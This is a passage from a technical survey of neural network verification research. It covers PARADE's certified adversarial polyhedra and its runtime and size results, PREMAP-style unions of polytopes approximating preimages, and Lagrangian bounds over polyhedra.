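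The ReLU planes make the verifier's relaxation on the polyhedron match the one that certified U, one hidden layer per pass. The linear bounds for the first hidden layer are exact, so after one pass each neuron in that layer that is undecided on U has the same range on the polyhedron as on U. In the next pass, the linear bounds for the second layer are therefore the same as in the proof for U, and the new planes make that layer's ranges match too. Once all hidden layers match, the margin bounds are positive on all of U, so PARADE can add any margin planes it still needs without shifting them, and the next check succeeds.

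By this argument, a network with H hidden layers needs at most H + 2 passes. Dimitrov and colleagues do not claim this limit, and their algorithm can report failure if it runs out of passes. The limit assumes that arithmetic is exact, that no margin bound is exactly zero, and that every neuron decided on O is also decided in the proof for U. If one of these conditions does not hold, the computation may take longer or fail, but U remains available as a certified region.

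The argument also implies that an input outside U can belong to P only if it keeps every undecided first-layer neuron within its range on U. When a neuron depends on many pixels, one pixel can leave its range on U if others compensate, but this is impossible when the neuron depends on a single pixel. For example, if a neuron receives x1 − 0.5 and x1 ranges from 0 to 0.7 on U, its adjusted plane is x1 ≤ 0.7, so P cannot extend past x1 = 0.7, however much room O leaves.

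### Two linear programs per undecided neuron

The bias adjustment takes little compute because it needs only minima over U, which is a box. The verifier computes its bounds over the polyhedron, so it solves two LPs for each neuron it needs to bound and one for each margin.

PARADE solves no LPs on the first pass, because the polyhedron is still the box O and ordinary DeepPoly is enough. As in the 2020 version, later passes skip neurons that are already decided. PARADE lists the undecided neurons on the first pass and reuses that list on all later ones.

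The list comes from O, which is larger than any region that PARADE certifies, so it can include neurons that are decided on U or P. The algorithm could skip more LPs by dropping a neuron from the list as soon as a later pass decides it.

The LPs also grow from pass to pass. Suppose 1,000 neurons of a ten-class network are undecided on O. The first pass adds up to 2,009 planes, two per undecided neuron and one per rival class. The second pass solves about 2,009 LPs, each with up to 2,009 slanted inequalities plus the limits on the pixels. If that pass fails, the next may have twice as many inequalities in each LP. Doubling the number of undecided neurons therefore doubles the number of LPs and the size of each one.

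The LPs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel. The layers must be processed in order, because the linear bounds of one layer depend on the ranges in the layers before it. Graphics processors speed up back-substitution but help less with LPs. According to *Beta-CROWN* (2021), CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster than an LP verifier, which is hard to run in parallel on such hardware. The LPs in that comparison describe the whole network, whereas PARADE's have only the pixels as variables, but both need a general solver. PARADE uses the commercial solver Gurobi on a 16-core CPU.

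### Why rotated and scaled images get only a box

For rotations, scalings and similar changes, PARADE works with the three or four parameters of the transformation instead of the pixels. A box then gives a range for each parameter, such as the angle or the scale. DeepPoly needs linear constraints on the pixels, so PARADE first converts these ranges using DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG combines sampling with optimisation to find linear constraints that enclose every image the transformations can produce.

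Dimitrov and colleagues skip the polyhedron stage here because that stage requires a verifier that loses precision only at activation functions. DeepPoly meets this condition for pixel changes, so the ReLU planes act on the only source of imprecision, and the margin bounds would be exact if every neuron were decided. DeepG already loses precision before the first neuron, when it encloses the transformed images. That loss would remain even if every neuron were decided, so the verifier might still fail to prove the margin.

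With so few parameters, using a polyhedron instead of a box would also enlarge the region less. The largest box in a four-dimensional simplex fills about 9% of its volume, so the simplex is about 11 times as large as the box. For 784 pixels, the ratio is about 10^339.

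## What the 2022 experiments show about size and time

In the 2022 experiments, PARADE took between 1.5 and 13.6 times as long to certify a polyhedron as to certify a box, depending on the network. Dimitrov and colleagues could only bound the number of images in the polyhedra, so it is less clear how much larger they were than the boxes. The median polyhedron contained at least as many images as the median box, and at most 10^36 to 10^81 times as many, depending on the network.

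### Five networks and 194 pairs

As in 2020, Dimitrov and colleagues used the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They chose budgets at which the attacks only sometimes succeeded. The attacks succeeded on 18 to 25 images per network, often with more than one wrong class, which gave 194 pairs of an image and a target class. A pair counted as a success if the certified region contained more than 1,000 images. Only the largest network, ConvBig for CIFAR-10, was trained adversarially. All experiments ran on one machine with a 16-core CPU and 64 GB of memory.

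The table gives mean times over all the pairs for each network.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Pairs | Box | Polyhedron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 1,610 | 0.045 | 53 | 114 s | 1,556 s | 13.6 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.12 | 32 | 74 s | 141 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.05 | 29 | 880 s | 5,636 s | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 0.006 | 44 | 113 s | 264 s | 2.3 |
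| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 36 | 404 s | 610 s | 1.5 |

Multiplying each mean time by the number of pairs gives a total of about 15 hours for the boxes and 79 hours for the polyhedra, or 5.3 times as long. Two networks, 8 × 200 and ConvBig for MNIST, account for 87% of the 79 hours.

The polyhedron times probably include the box stage. Dimitrov and colleagues don't state this, but they describe the times as the "average runtime of all algorithms", and the algorithm for polyhedra starts with the box stage. If they do include it, the polyhedron stage alone took between 67 seconds (ConvSmall for MNIST) and 4,756 seconds (ConvBig for MNIST). If the times leave out the box stage, every ratio in the table rises by 1, and the range becomes 2.5 to 14.6.

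The paper's introduction gives a time of about two minutes for regions of 10^573 images on a CIFAR-10 network, but in the results, boxes of that size took 404 seconds on average, or almost seven minutes. Boxes for the smaller CIFAR-10 network took 113 seconds and contain 10^486 images, so the introduction may have combined the size from one network with the time from the other.

### Why the smallest network has the highest ratio

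The smallest network has the highest ratio and the largest has the lowest. A likely reason is the number of undecided neurons, because PARADE skips the LPs for all the others. Dimitrov and colleagues do not report this number, so this explanation is an inference.

PARADE must have skipped most of the LPs for the largest network. If all 62,464 of its neurons were undecided, one pass over the polyhedron would require about 125,000 LPs, each with 3,072 variables and a similarly large number of slanted inequalities. The polyhedron stage took about 206 seconds, which would leave 1.6 milliseconds per LP even if one pass were enough. No general solver is likely to be that fast on such problems, even with 16 cores. The 8 × 200 network has only 1,600 hidden neurons, or about 3,200 LPs per pass, but its polyhedron stage took about 1,442 seconds, possibly because most of its neurons were undecided.

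The quality of the first bounds is also consistent with this. On 8 × 200 and ConvBig for MNIST, the two networks with the highest ratios, the margin bounds on the outer box were so poor that PARADE had to shrink the box uniformly first. DeepPoly loses precision only at undecided neurons, so very poor bounds suggest that there were many of them.

The two ConvBig networks both have six layers and are similar in size, but the polyhedron stage took 23 times as long on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Undecided neurons add both LPs and inequalities, so the time should grow at least with the square of their number. About five times as many undecided neurons on MNIST could therefore explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 network had a much smaller budget, which narrows the range of each neuron's input. Its adversarial training may also have left more neurons decided, as the penalty of Croce and colleagues did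 in 2019.

Other differences between the networks probably contribute. Every neuron in the 8 × 200 network depends on all 784 pixels, so its inequalities have few zero coefficients, and solvers are usually slower on such problems. An early neuron in a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the image. The 8 × 200 network also has the most layers, and deeper networks may need more passes. Neither property explains the difference between the two ConvBig networks, which are both convolutional and equally deep.

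Dimitrov and colleagues say that most certifiable regions leave only a few neurons undecided, but PARADE's list of undecided neurons comes from the outer box, which is usually not certifiable. A region with few undecided neurons could therefore still take a long time to compute.

### How much larger the polyhedra might be

Dimitrov uses the size of the certified box U as the lower limit on each polyhedron's size and the size of a box around the polyhedron as the upper limit. The table gives the medians, and its last column converts the largest possible ratio between the two medians into a factor per input, with 784 inputs for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

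| Network | Images in certified box | Images in box around polyhedron | Largest ratio of medians | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 10^121 | 10^191 | 10^70 | 1.23 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 10^494 | 10^561 | 10^67 | 1.22 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 10^137 | 10^173 | 10^36 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 10^486 | 10^543 | 10^57 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 10^573 | 10^654 | 10^81 | 1.06 |

For 8 × 200, the median polyhedron contains between 10^121 and 10^191 images, and the true number could be close to either end. In the two-input example, the polyhedron has an area of 0.82 and lies between a certified box of area 0.49 and a surrounding box of area 1. Its area is much closer to the upper limit on a logarithmic scale. But a polyhedron can fill only a tiny part of the box around it, as a simplex does in high dimensions.

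The upper figures may depend more on the attacks than on the polyhedra. In the 2020 tests, the box around the polyhedron stayed as large as the outer box O even after 71 cuts. Dimitrov and colleagues do not give the size of O for the 2022 experiments, so their results don't show whether this happened again.

Even the largest possible gains are small per pixel. If the median polyhedron for ConvBig on CIFAR-10 were as large as the box around it, it would hold as many images as a certified box with 6% more levels per colour value. For the MNIST networks, the increase would be at most 11% to 23%. Across hundreds or thousands of inputs, these increases multiply to factors of 10^36 or more.

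The medians also don't give an upper limit on the typical gain for a single pair. Suppose three certified boxes contain 10^100, 10^200 and 10^300 images, and the boxes around their polyhedra contain 10^190, 10^210 and 10^390. The medians, 10^200 and 10^210, differ by a factor of only 10^10, but two of the three polyhedra could be up to 10^90 times as large as their certified boxes. Finding the typical gain would require the ratio for each pair and a better estimate of the number of images in each polyhedron.

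### How many pixels the certified boxes leave free

The box sizes also limit how many pixels can vary in a certified box. A pixel that can vary has at least two levels, so k such pixels give at least 2^k images. A box with 10^121 images can have at most about 400 varying pixels out of 784. The rest, about half the image, can each take only one level that an image file can store. By the same calculation, at most 53% to 62% of the inputs can vary in a median-size box for ConvBig on MNIST and the two CIFAR-10 networks. The calculation gives no limit for ConvSmall on MNIST, because its boxes average more than four levels per pixel.

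This is surprising because Dimitrov and colleagues expected their LP to fix only a few pixels and leave most others with a wide range. Some pixels may already have been fixed in the outer box because every attack gave them the same value. Others may have a range narrower than one brightness level. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the budget allows only three or five levels per colour value.

The paper's pictures of individual regions show which pixels can vary. In one region for ConvBig on MNIST, the network classifies 10^284 versions of a 5 as a 3. Most of the background pixels near the edges can vary a lot, and the few pixels with the widest ranges are all part of the digit.

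The pictures also show that the regions differ greatly in size. Three boxes for ConvSmall on MNIST contain 10^520, 10^652 and 10^708 images. The largest is 10^188 times the size of the smallest, while the medians for boxes and polyhedra on this network differ by a factor of 10^67. Because the medians come from only 32 pairs, a different choice of images could change them considerably.

### Larger gains from a better box

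Changing how the box shrinks affected the medians more than slanted faces could have. Dimitrov and colleagues used uniform shrinking as a baseline.

| Network | Pairs certified: uniform | Pairs certified: PARADE | Time: uniform | Time: PARADE | Images: uniform | Images: PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 41 of 53 | 53 of 53 | 272 s | 114 s | 10^24 | 10^121 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 171 s | 74 s | 10^339 | 10^494 |
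| MNIST ConvBig | 15 of 29 | 28 of 29 | 1,933 s | 880 s | 10^9 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 28 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 238 s | 113 s | 10^360 | 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 479 s | 404 s | 10^380 | 10^573 |

PARADE certified boxes for 193 of the 194 pairs, and uniform shrinking did so for 141. For the remaining pair, the outer box contained fewer than 1,000 images, too few for any region inside it to count as a success. PARADE's median boxes were 10^97 to 10^193 times as large as those from uniform shrinking. On every network, this ratio is greater than the largest possible ratio between the medians for polyhedra and boxes. PARADE's boxes also took less time than uniform shrinking on every network, whereas the polyhedra took more on all but ConvSmall for MNIST.

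The certified boxes from 2022 compare well with the polyhedra from 2020. On ConvSmall for MNIST, with the same budget, the boxes around the 2020 polyhedra contained a median of 10^441 images. The 2022 boxes contained a median of 10^494 and took 74 seconds on average instead of 399. The comparison is rough because the 2020 test had twice as many pairs and used different attacks.

Dimitrov and colleagues also compared PARADE with the 2019 method of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, which adjusts each width by gradient descent. The 2019 code supported only fully connected networks, so they used it to train a new 8 × 200 network and extended the method to adversarial regions. Both methods started from the same outer boxes and ran for about 200 seconds per region. PARADE succeeded on all 84 regions, with a median size of 10^184, while the older method succeeded on 76, with a median of 10^46.

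The 10^138-fold difference in size is a factor of about 1.5 per pixel. Since both methods produce boxes, the difference comes entirely from how they choose and certify the limits. The test covered a single network, so the factor could be different on others. The PARADE boxes in this test were also 10^63 times as large as those on the first 8 × 200 network, although the two networks have the same architecture. How a network is trained can therefore affect the size of a region as much as the region's shape does.

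### Rotations and other geometric changes

For geometric changes, the experiments covered nine combinations of a network and a set of transformations, with 392 pairs in total. The networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to certify. PARADE split each outer box into two pieces and shrank each piece separately. The baseline split the box into more pieces, up to 40, and did not shrink them. PARADE succeeded on 356 pairs and the baseline on 33, although the baseline generally had about as much time or more. PARADE's mean times ranged from 370 to 1,481 seconds.

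Small rotations, scalings and shears of CIFAR-10 images had the highest lower limit, with a median of 10^599 images per region and a median upper limit of 10^1173. Both limits are for the number of images that satisfy the linear constraints DeepG places around the transformed images, including some that no combination of the transformations would produce. Those extra images still count as certified attacks because DeepPoly proves the margin for every image that satisfies the constraints.

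Dimitrov and colleagues also tested the constant c, which sets how cautiously PARADE shrinks the box. The table gives results for 46 pairs on ConvBig for MNIST, with scaling by up to 20% and shifts of up to one pixel.

| c | Iterations | Time | Pairs certified | Images (lower to upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.6 | 264 s | 25 | 10^59 to 10^167 |
| 0.55 | 2.9 | 333 s | 36 | 10^52 to 10^162 |
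| 0.65 | 4.5 | 441 s | 42 | 10^64 to 10^174 |
| 0.75 | 6.7 | 585 s | 44 | 10^67 to 10^181 |
| 0.85 | 10.6 | 871 s | 44 | 10^113 to 10^199 |

Raising c from 0.65 to 0.85 doubled the time and multiplied the lower limit by 10^49. The upper limit also rose, so the regions probably grew, but the intervals overlap too much to prove it. Both limits dipped slightly at 0.55, where eleven more pairs succeeded than at 0.45. If these were harder cases with small regions, they would have lowered the median.

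Extra time can therefore go toward improving a box or computing a polyhedron. A fair comparison of the two shapes would give both the same amount of time, but Dimitrov and colleagues did not run one. On 8 × 200, for example, the box stage could have run for 1,556 seconds instead of 114. In the pixel experiments, PARADE could have used the extra time to lower c more slowly.

### What the regions add to an attack

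The paper includes two tests of whether certified regions are useful beyond their size. Both used boxes.

The first test compared certified boxes with regions that only appear to be adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an existing method that tests random samples from a region and accepts the region if at least 90% of them are adversarial. On one of the geometric experiments with ConvBig for MNIST, this method produced 24 regions, while PARADE certified 44. On average, 95.5% of samples in the 24 regions were adversarial, but the failures were concentrated in certain places. Dimitrov and colleagues also sampled the corner of each region closest to the original image, using a tenth of the region's width in each dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, including nine corners where none were.

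With three parameters, such a corner makes up only a thousandth of the region, so it hardly affects the average. But a certified region, whether a box or a polyhedron, cannot contain such a corner.

The second test used randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network outputs most often. Dimitrov and colleagues measured an attack's strength by computing a radius around the attacked image within which, with high statistical confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same wrong answer. They compared the midpoint of PARADE's certified box with the individual attacks used to build the outer box.

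On average, the individual attacks were 16% to 48% as strong as the midpoint. An attack at the 95th percentile was 37% to 61% as strong, so choosing a strong attack from the sample closes part of the gap. The midpoint of the uniformly shrunk box was 26% to 59% as strong. The comparison favours PARADE somewhat, because Dimitrov and colleagues chose the noise level at which PARADE's attack was strongest and used it for every method. Tuning the noise for each individual attack would have taken too much computing time.

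The midpoint is a single image from the box, and the test did not use the polyhedron. Dimitrov and colleagues also moved the midpoint closer to the original image when it was beyond the allowed distance, so the image they tested may lie outside the certified box. A central point of the polyhedron might be a stronger attack because the polyhedron extends further, but the experiments provide no evidence of this.

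### Replication and reuse

The times and sizes come from one team, one implementation and one machine. A limited search found no independent replication up to 2026 and no later work that reuses PARADE's polyhedra, but it did not cover all the papers that cite PARADE, so some may exist. The team released its code, so others could count the undecided neurons or time the two stages separately. Dimitrov and colleagues name scale as the main practical limit, because the verifiers that PARADE relies on could not yet handle networks for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

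## 2023 to 2026: covering the region with many polyhedra

PARADE returns one convex polyhedron and does not estimate how much of the adversarial region lies outside it. Since 2023, several groups have tried to cover most of a preimage, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps to a given set of outputs. The adversarial region is the preimage of the outputs where a wrong target class scores highest, restricted to inputs within the budget.

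The cover is a union of polytopes, so it can follow a boundary that bends inwards, which a single convex region cannot do. In the running example, the exact "neuron off" and "neuron on" pieces together cover the whole adversarial region.

Larger networks have far too many activation patterns to list, so the newer methods leave some neurons undecided in each piece. This makes the pieces larger and fewer, but they leave part of the preimage uncovered.

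### Splitting until the union is large enough

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, build the union from the inside, so every polytope provably lies in the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, improved the method and added a version that encloses the preimage from outside. The inner version starts with a box of inputs and works as follows:

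1. It computes a linear lower bound on every margin. These bounds define a polytope of certified inputs, as in the polyhedral envelope of 2019.
2. It adjusts the linear relaxation to make this polytope larger.
3. It uses random samples to estimate the coverage, which is the union's share of the preimage's volume. If the coverage has reached a target such as 90%, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it takes the region where the polytope misses the most volume, splits it in two, and repeats the first two steps on each half.

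A user can stop at any time and keep a valid union.

The split can halve the range of one input or separate the points where one ReLU is on from those where it is off. In the running example, the first polytope is the triangle where x1 + x2 is below 1, which covers 57% of the region. One split on the neuron gives the two exact parts, which together cover the whole region. Another option is to split on x1 at 0.5. In the left half, z is at most 0.5 and the bound becomes 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/3, which is positive everywhere except at one corner. In the right half, the bound is positive where x1 + x2 is below 1.25. The two polytopes have areas of 0.5 and 0.25 and together cover 86% of the region. Splitting the right half again, on x2 at 0.5, covers the rest, for a total of three polytopes.

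### Bounds chosen for volume

Verifiers usually choose the slope α of an undecided ReLU's lower line, r ≥ αz, to raise the lowest value of the margin's bound over the whole region. This helps certify the whole region, but the resulting slope can be useless for finding a smaller part that can be certified.

Suppose the margin is r − 0.25 and z ranges from −1 to 1. The lower bound is αz − 0.25, and its minimum is −α − 0.25, which is highest when α = 0. But the bound is then −0.25 everywhere, so it certifies no inputs. With α = 1, the minimum falls to −1.25, but the bound is positive wherever z is above 0.25, which is the entire preimage.

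Zhang and colleagues therefore choose α to maximise the polytope's volume. Counting the sample points inside the polytope gives an estimate of the volume but no useful gradient, because a small change in α usually leaves the count the same. They replace the count with a smooth score. A sample x is inside if the smallest of the bounds g_1(x), …, g_K(x) is positive, so its score is

σ( −log Σ_i exp(−g_i(x)) ), with σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y).

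The logarithm approximates the smallest bound, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at zero. Gradient steps then adjust the slopes to raise the total score. Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, so a polytope's proof holds even if an unrepresentative sample makes the polytope smaller.

### Choosing an input or a neuron

The algorithm chooses which input to split on by trying each one and comparing the resulting pairs of polytopes. The 2023 version compared their estimated volumes. Early in the search, many polytopes are empty and all the volumes are zero, so the 2024 version uses a smooth score that also measures how close the samples are to being inside the polytopes. On three control tasks, this change reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the computing time by 51% on average.

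Trying a split on every input is practical for a controller with four or eight inputs, but impractical for an image with 784 pixels. Each split would also achieve little. If a neuron adds up all the pixels with equal weights, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's range by only 0.06%. Splitting on the neuron instead fixes whether it is active or inactive in each half, which removes its relaxation error from both. Zhang and colleagues choose the neuron that divides the samples most evenly.

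In 2023, Zhang and colleagues stated as a proposition that splitting a region never shrinks the union of polyhedra. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote only that splitting typically improves the approximation. The weaker claim is safer because a verifier such as CROWN can compute a worse bound on a smaller region.

A split also restricts the values of other neurons. Computing their new limits exactly would take two LPs per neuron, as in PARADE. The 2024 version instead uses a technique from Beta-CROWN. On the side where z ≤ 0, it adds a term β·z, with β ≥ 0, to the margin's lower bound. The term is never positive there, so the bound remains valid. Because the term is added during back-substitution, it can cancel other terms that would have needed a loose line in an earlier layer, and so raise the final bound. The algorithm adjusts β together with α.

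### Why a deeper neuron does not switch along a plane

A first-layer neuron switches along a plane, but a deeper neuron receives the outputs of other ReLUs, so the surface where it switches has bends.

One example is the second-layer neuron from the discussion of partial patterns, which receives z = max(0, p) + max(0, q) − 1. For p and q between −1.2 and 1.2, the neuron switches along the line p + q = 1 where p and q are both positive, along p = 1 where q is negative, and along q = 1 where p is negative. Because this boundary is not a single straight line, z ≥ 0 cannot be one of the linear inequalities that define a polytope.

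The verifier has linear bounds on the neuron, g(x) ≤ z ≤ G(x). Zhang and colleagues replace the bent surface with a plane such as g(x) = 0, adding the constraint g(x) ≥ 0 to one piece and g(x) ≤ 0 to the other. They note that any linear function between g and G would also keep the pieces disjoint. Disjoint pieces are convenient because their volumes can be added.

Even if the pieces are disjoint, one of them can be incorrect. In the example, one valid lower bound is g = p + q − 1. The point (1.2, −1) lies on the side where g is negative, but z is 0.2 there, so the neuron is on. If the margin is 0.1 − max(0, z), its true value there is −0.1. A bound that treats the neuron as off would give 0.1 and wrongly certify the point.

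A sound rule is to use g(x) ≥ 0 for the piece where the neuron is on and G(x) ≤ 0 for the piece where it is off. PARADE uses the same two planes but adds both to a single polyhedron, so it has to shift them. Here G = 0.5(p + q) + 0.2, so the pieces are p + q ≥ 1 and p + q ≤ −0.4. The neuron is on throughout the first and off throughout the second. The strip between them belongs to neither piece, but it disappears once the neurons for p and q are decided, because g and G are then equal.

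*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, PREMAP2. Its pseudocode keeps the original conditions z < 0 and z ≥ 0, which is sound and leaves no strip, but the resulting pieces may have bent faces. The coverage estimate counts samples in these bent pieces, so a union of true polytopes inside them could cover less.

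### Results from 2 inputs to 784

The table gives the 2024 paper's results for unions built from the inside. The target coverage was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others. The control tasks used input splitting, and the MNIST tasks used ReLU splitting.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
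| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole (Cartpole) | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.07 | 784 | 600 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

Matoba and Fleuret's exact method, which lists the linear pieces, could handle only the first two tasks. It averaged 53 minutes per parking preimage and 106 minutes per VCAS network. For VCAS, it needed 131 polytopes, compared with 15 for PREMAP. The VCAS problem was small even for an exact method, because one of the four inputs was fixed and 21 planes divide a three-dimensional space into at most 1,562 pieces.

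For the MNIST tasks, the preimage is the set of correctly classified images within the budget. Covering 75% of it is hard with 784 inputs, because a box that keeps 99% of every pixel's range has only 0.04% of the volume. Raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the budget box by about 10^52, but the number of polytopes rose only from 2 to 40.

The β terms were important here. Without them, the algorithm used 247 polytopes at ε = 0.07, and at ε = 0.09 it produced 733 polytopes in 507 seconds but covered only 16.5%.

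### Where the unions stop growing

In other tests, an attacker could change only a small patch of an MNIST image, but could set each pixel in it to any brightness. For a 3 by 3 pixel patch at the centre, one polytope covered the whole input region. For a 4 by 4 patch there, 678 polytopes covered 43%. In a corner, seven polytopes covered 86% for a 7 by 7 patch, but 954 covered only 21% for an 8 by 7 patch.

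Varying the 16 pixels in the 4-by-4 patch was harder than varying all 784 pixels by up to 0.09, so the number of free inputs is a poor guide to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that central pixels affect the output more and leave more neurons undecided. Each split on a neuron can double the number of pieces, so a few dozen influential neurons are enough to use up the available time.

Wider input ranges have a similar effect on controllers. For Dubinsrejoin, a flight-control task with a network of 512 hidden neurons, tripling the range of one input raised the number of polytopes from 211 to 677 and the time from 183 to 590 seconds.

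PREMAP2 made it practical to analyze convolutional networks under some patch attacks. Its main change is to prefer splitting neurons whose relaxation loses the most precision, rather than neurons that divide the samples evenly. One of its four criteria is −l·u/(u − l), the height μ of the triangle at z = 0. The others measure how much the relaxation's looseness affects the bounds on the network's output.

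PREMAP2 also draws new samples as the regions shrink. The original algorithm divided a fixed set among them, so a region produced by ten even splits would hold only about ten of 10,000 samples. Random points from the whole box rarely land in regions this small, so PREMAP2 switches to hit-and-run sampling. From a point in the polytope, this method draws a line in a random direction, finds where it leaves the polytope, and moves to a random point on the segment inside. It repeats this several times before recording a sample.

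Björklund and colleagues tested patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels on colour photographs of German traffic signs. They compared PREMAP2 with PREMAP and with ProbSpec, a method by Boetius and colleagues that splits only on inputs. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method reached 90% coverage from the inside within ten minutes.

| Method | Splits on | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
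|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | inputs | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | neurons | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | neurons | 85% | 70% |

Some tasks needed no split. Of the rest, PREMAP2 completed 79% for the fully connected network and 68% for the convolutional one, while ProbSpec completed 4% and 5%.

The first layer of the convolutional network has 28,800 neurons. This size implies that each neuron takes input from 3 by 3 pixels, so a 6-by-6-pixel patch affects at most 2,048 of them. The results therefore don't show that PREMAP2 could cover the region if every pixel varied, as in PARADE's experiments.

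Input splitting is still better for some small problems. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP split on inputs and covered 75% of the preimage in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 split on ReLUs and covered only 46.5% of the same preimage in ten minutes.

### Unions of boxes

Covering a region with a slanted boundary takes many more boxes than polytopes. In the running example, two polytopes cover the whole region, but boxes can only form a staircase under the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. With one box for the left half and k narrower boxes for the right half, the uncovered area is 0.125/k, so covering 99% of the region takes 16 boxes. With n inputs and a face tilted towards all of them, halving the uncovered volume takes roughly 2^(n−1) times as many boxes.

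Boxes are much easier to use, however. Their volumes are quick to compute exactly, and a program can draw a random point from a box by choosing each coordinate separately. Programs can also find candidate boxes without linear bounds by fitting decision trees to labelled samples. A decision tree tests one input at a time, so each of its leaves is a box.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses such boxes to train a network that marks the states from which a controller can keep a system safe. Every marked state must be safe and lead to another marked state. The states that violate these conditions form a preimage. Clement and colleagues train many randomised trees on sampled states and keep the boxes that the trees consistently label as violations. These boxes cover a chosen share of the violations with high confidence,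 based on an earlier result by Marzari and colleagues.

This is a weaker guarantee than a certified region, because the boxes can contain states that violate nothing. It is enough for training because Clement and colleagues check every state they sample from the boxes, and an exact verifier later checks the finished network.

On a robot arm with six state variables, the final network marked 70% of the truly safe states as safe, compared with 49% when an attack algorithm supplied the violations one by one. On Cartpole, the shares were 45% with boxes and 46% with the attack algorithm. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the curved boundary of the violating region, which boxes fit only coarsely, and suggest tilted boxes or polyhedra as future work. Even on Cartpole, training with boxes took 33 minutes instead of 139.

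Björklund and colleagues compared the two shapes on a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons that predicts whether a person has a high income. They wanted the probability of a high-income prediction for women and for men. PREMAP2 split on both neurons, which made its polytopes exact. ProbSpec's boxes left a gap, placing the probability for women between 56.4% and 57.4%. But PREMAP2 had to estimate the probability of its polytopes by sampling, and its answer of 58.4% had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between runs. ProbSpec's bounds did not vary, so in this case the boxes' simpler volumes mattered more than the polytopes' better fit.

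### What a coverage figure proves

Linear bounds prove that the network gives the stated answer at every point of a sound polytope. The coverage figure separately measures how much of the preimage the polytopes contain, which sampling can only estimate.

In low dimensions, an exact volume calculation can close this gap. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used estimates during the search and computed the exact volume once the estimate reached the target. For one parking space, two polytopes filled 95.2% of the input square, proving that the network gives the right answer on at least 95% of it. For a VCAS scenario, six polytopes filled 90.8% of the input box. Since the preimage cannot be larger than the box, the polytopes must also cover at least these percentages of the preimage.

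The 2024 pseudocode omits the exact calculation and relies on the estimate, although Zhang and colleagues still describe the procedure as sound. By their 2023 reasoning, an estimate alone cannot establish soundness. An exact calculation is generally impractical with hundreds of inputs, so the coverage figures for MNIST are estimates.

PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals by bootstrapping, recalculating the volumes many times from random selections of the same samples. With 2,000 samples, 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tasks. But bootstrapping cannot reveal a part of the region that no sample has hit. If all 2,000 samples of a box lie in the union, every recalculation gives 100%, even though, at 95% confidence, up to 0.15% of the volume could still be outside the union.

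For an MNIST image with ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN reached its 300-second time limit without determining whether the network was robust. PREMAP found two polytopes in three seconds that covered 100% of the budget box, up to sampling error. This is strong evidence that adversarial images are rare in the box, but it does not prove that there are none, because sampling can miss a small uncovered part.

Sampling also makes these methods harder to apply to attacks. To cover an adversarial region, the algorithm needs adversarial samples, but random images from a budget box may include none even if an attack can find some. The search would have to start from a smaller box, such as the one PARADE fits around its sampled attacks.

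## 2023 to 2026: bounding neurons over a polyhedron without a linear program for each

PARADE solves two LPs per undecided neuron to certify a polyhedron, and on one network in the 2022 experiments, certifying the polyhedron took 13.6 times as long as certifying the box. Since 2023, two groups have shown how to bound neurons under linear constraints without an LP solver. The bounds can be slightly looser, but in one test on a GPU, computing them was almost 900 times as fast as using a commercial solver. So the LPs no longer have to be the bottleneck, although neither group tested this on adversarial regions like PARADE's.

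### A valid bound from any multipliers

Suppose the verifier needs the minimum of a·x + b on the part of a box that satisfies several slanted inequalities, g_i·x ≤ h_i. It gives each inequality a multiplier β_i ≥ 0 and adds β_i·(g_i·x − h_i) to the function. Inside the polyhedron, each added term is zero or negative, so

a·x + b ≥ a·x + b + Σ_i β_i·(g_i·x − h_i).

The right side is again linear in x. The verifier can ignore the slanted inequalities and minimise this function over the whole box with the closed form. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound lower bound, called a Lagrangian dual bound. If the polyhedron is not empty, the best multipliers give exactly the LP's minimum.

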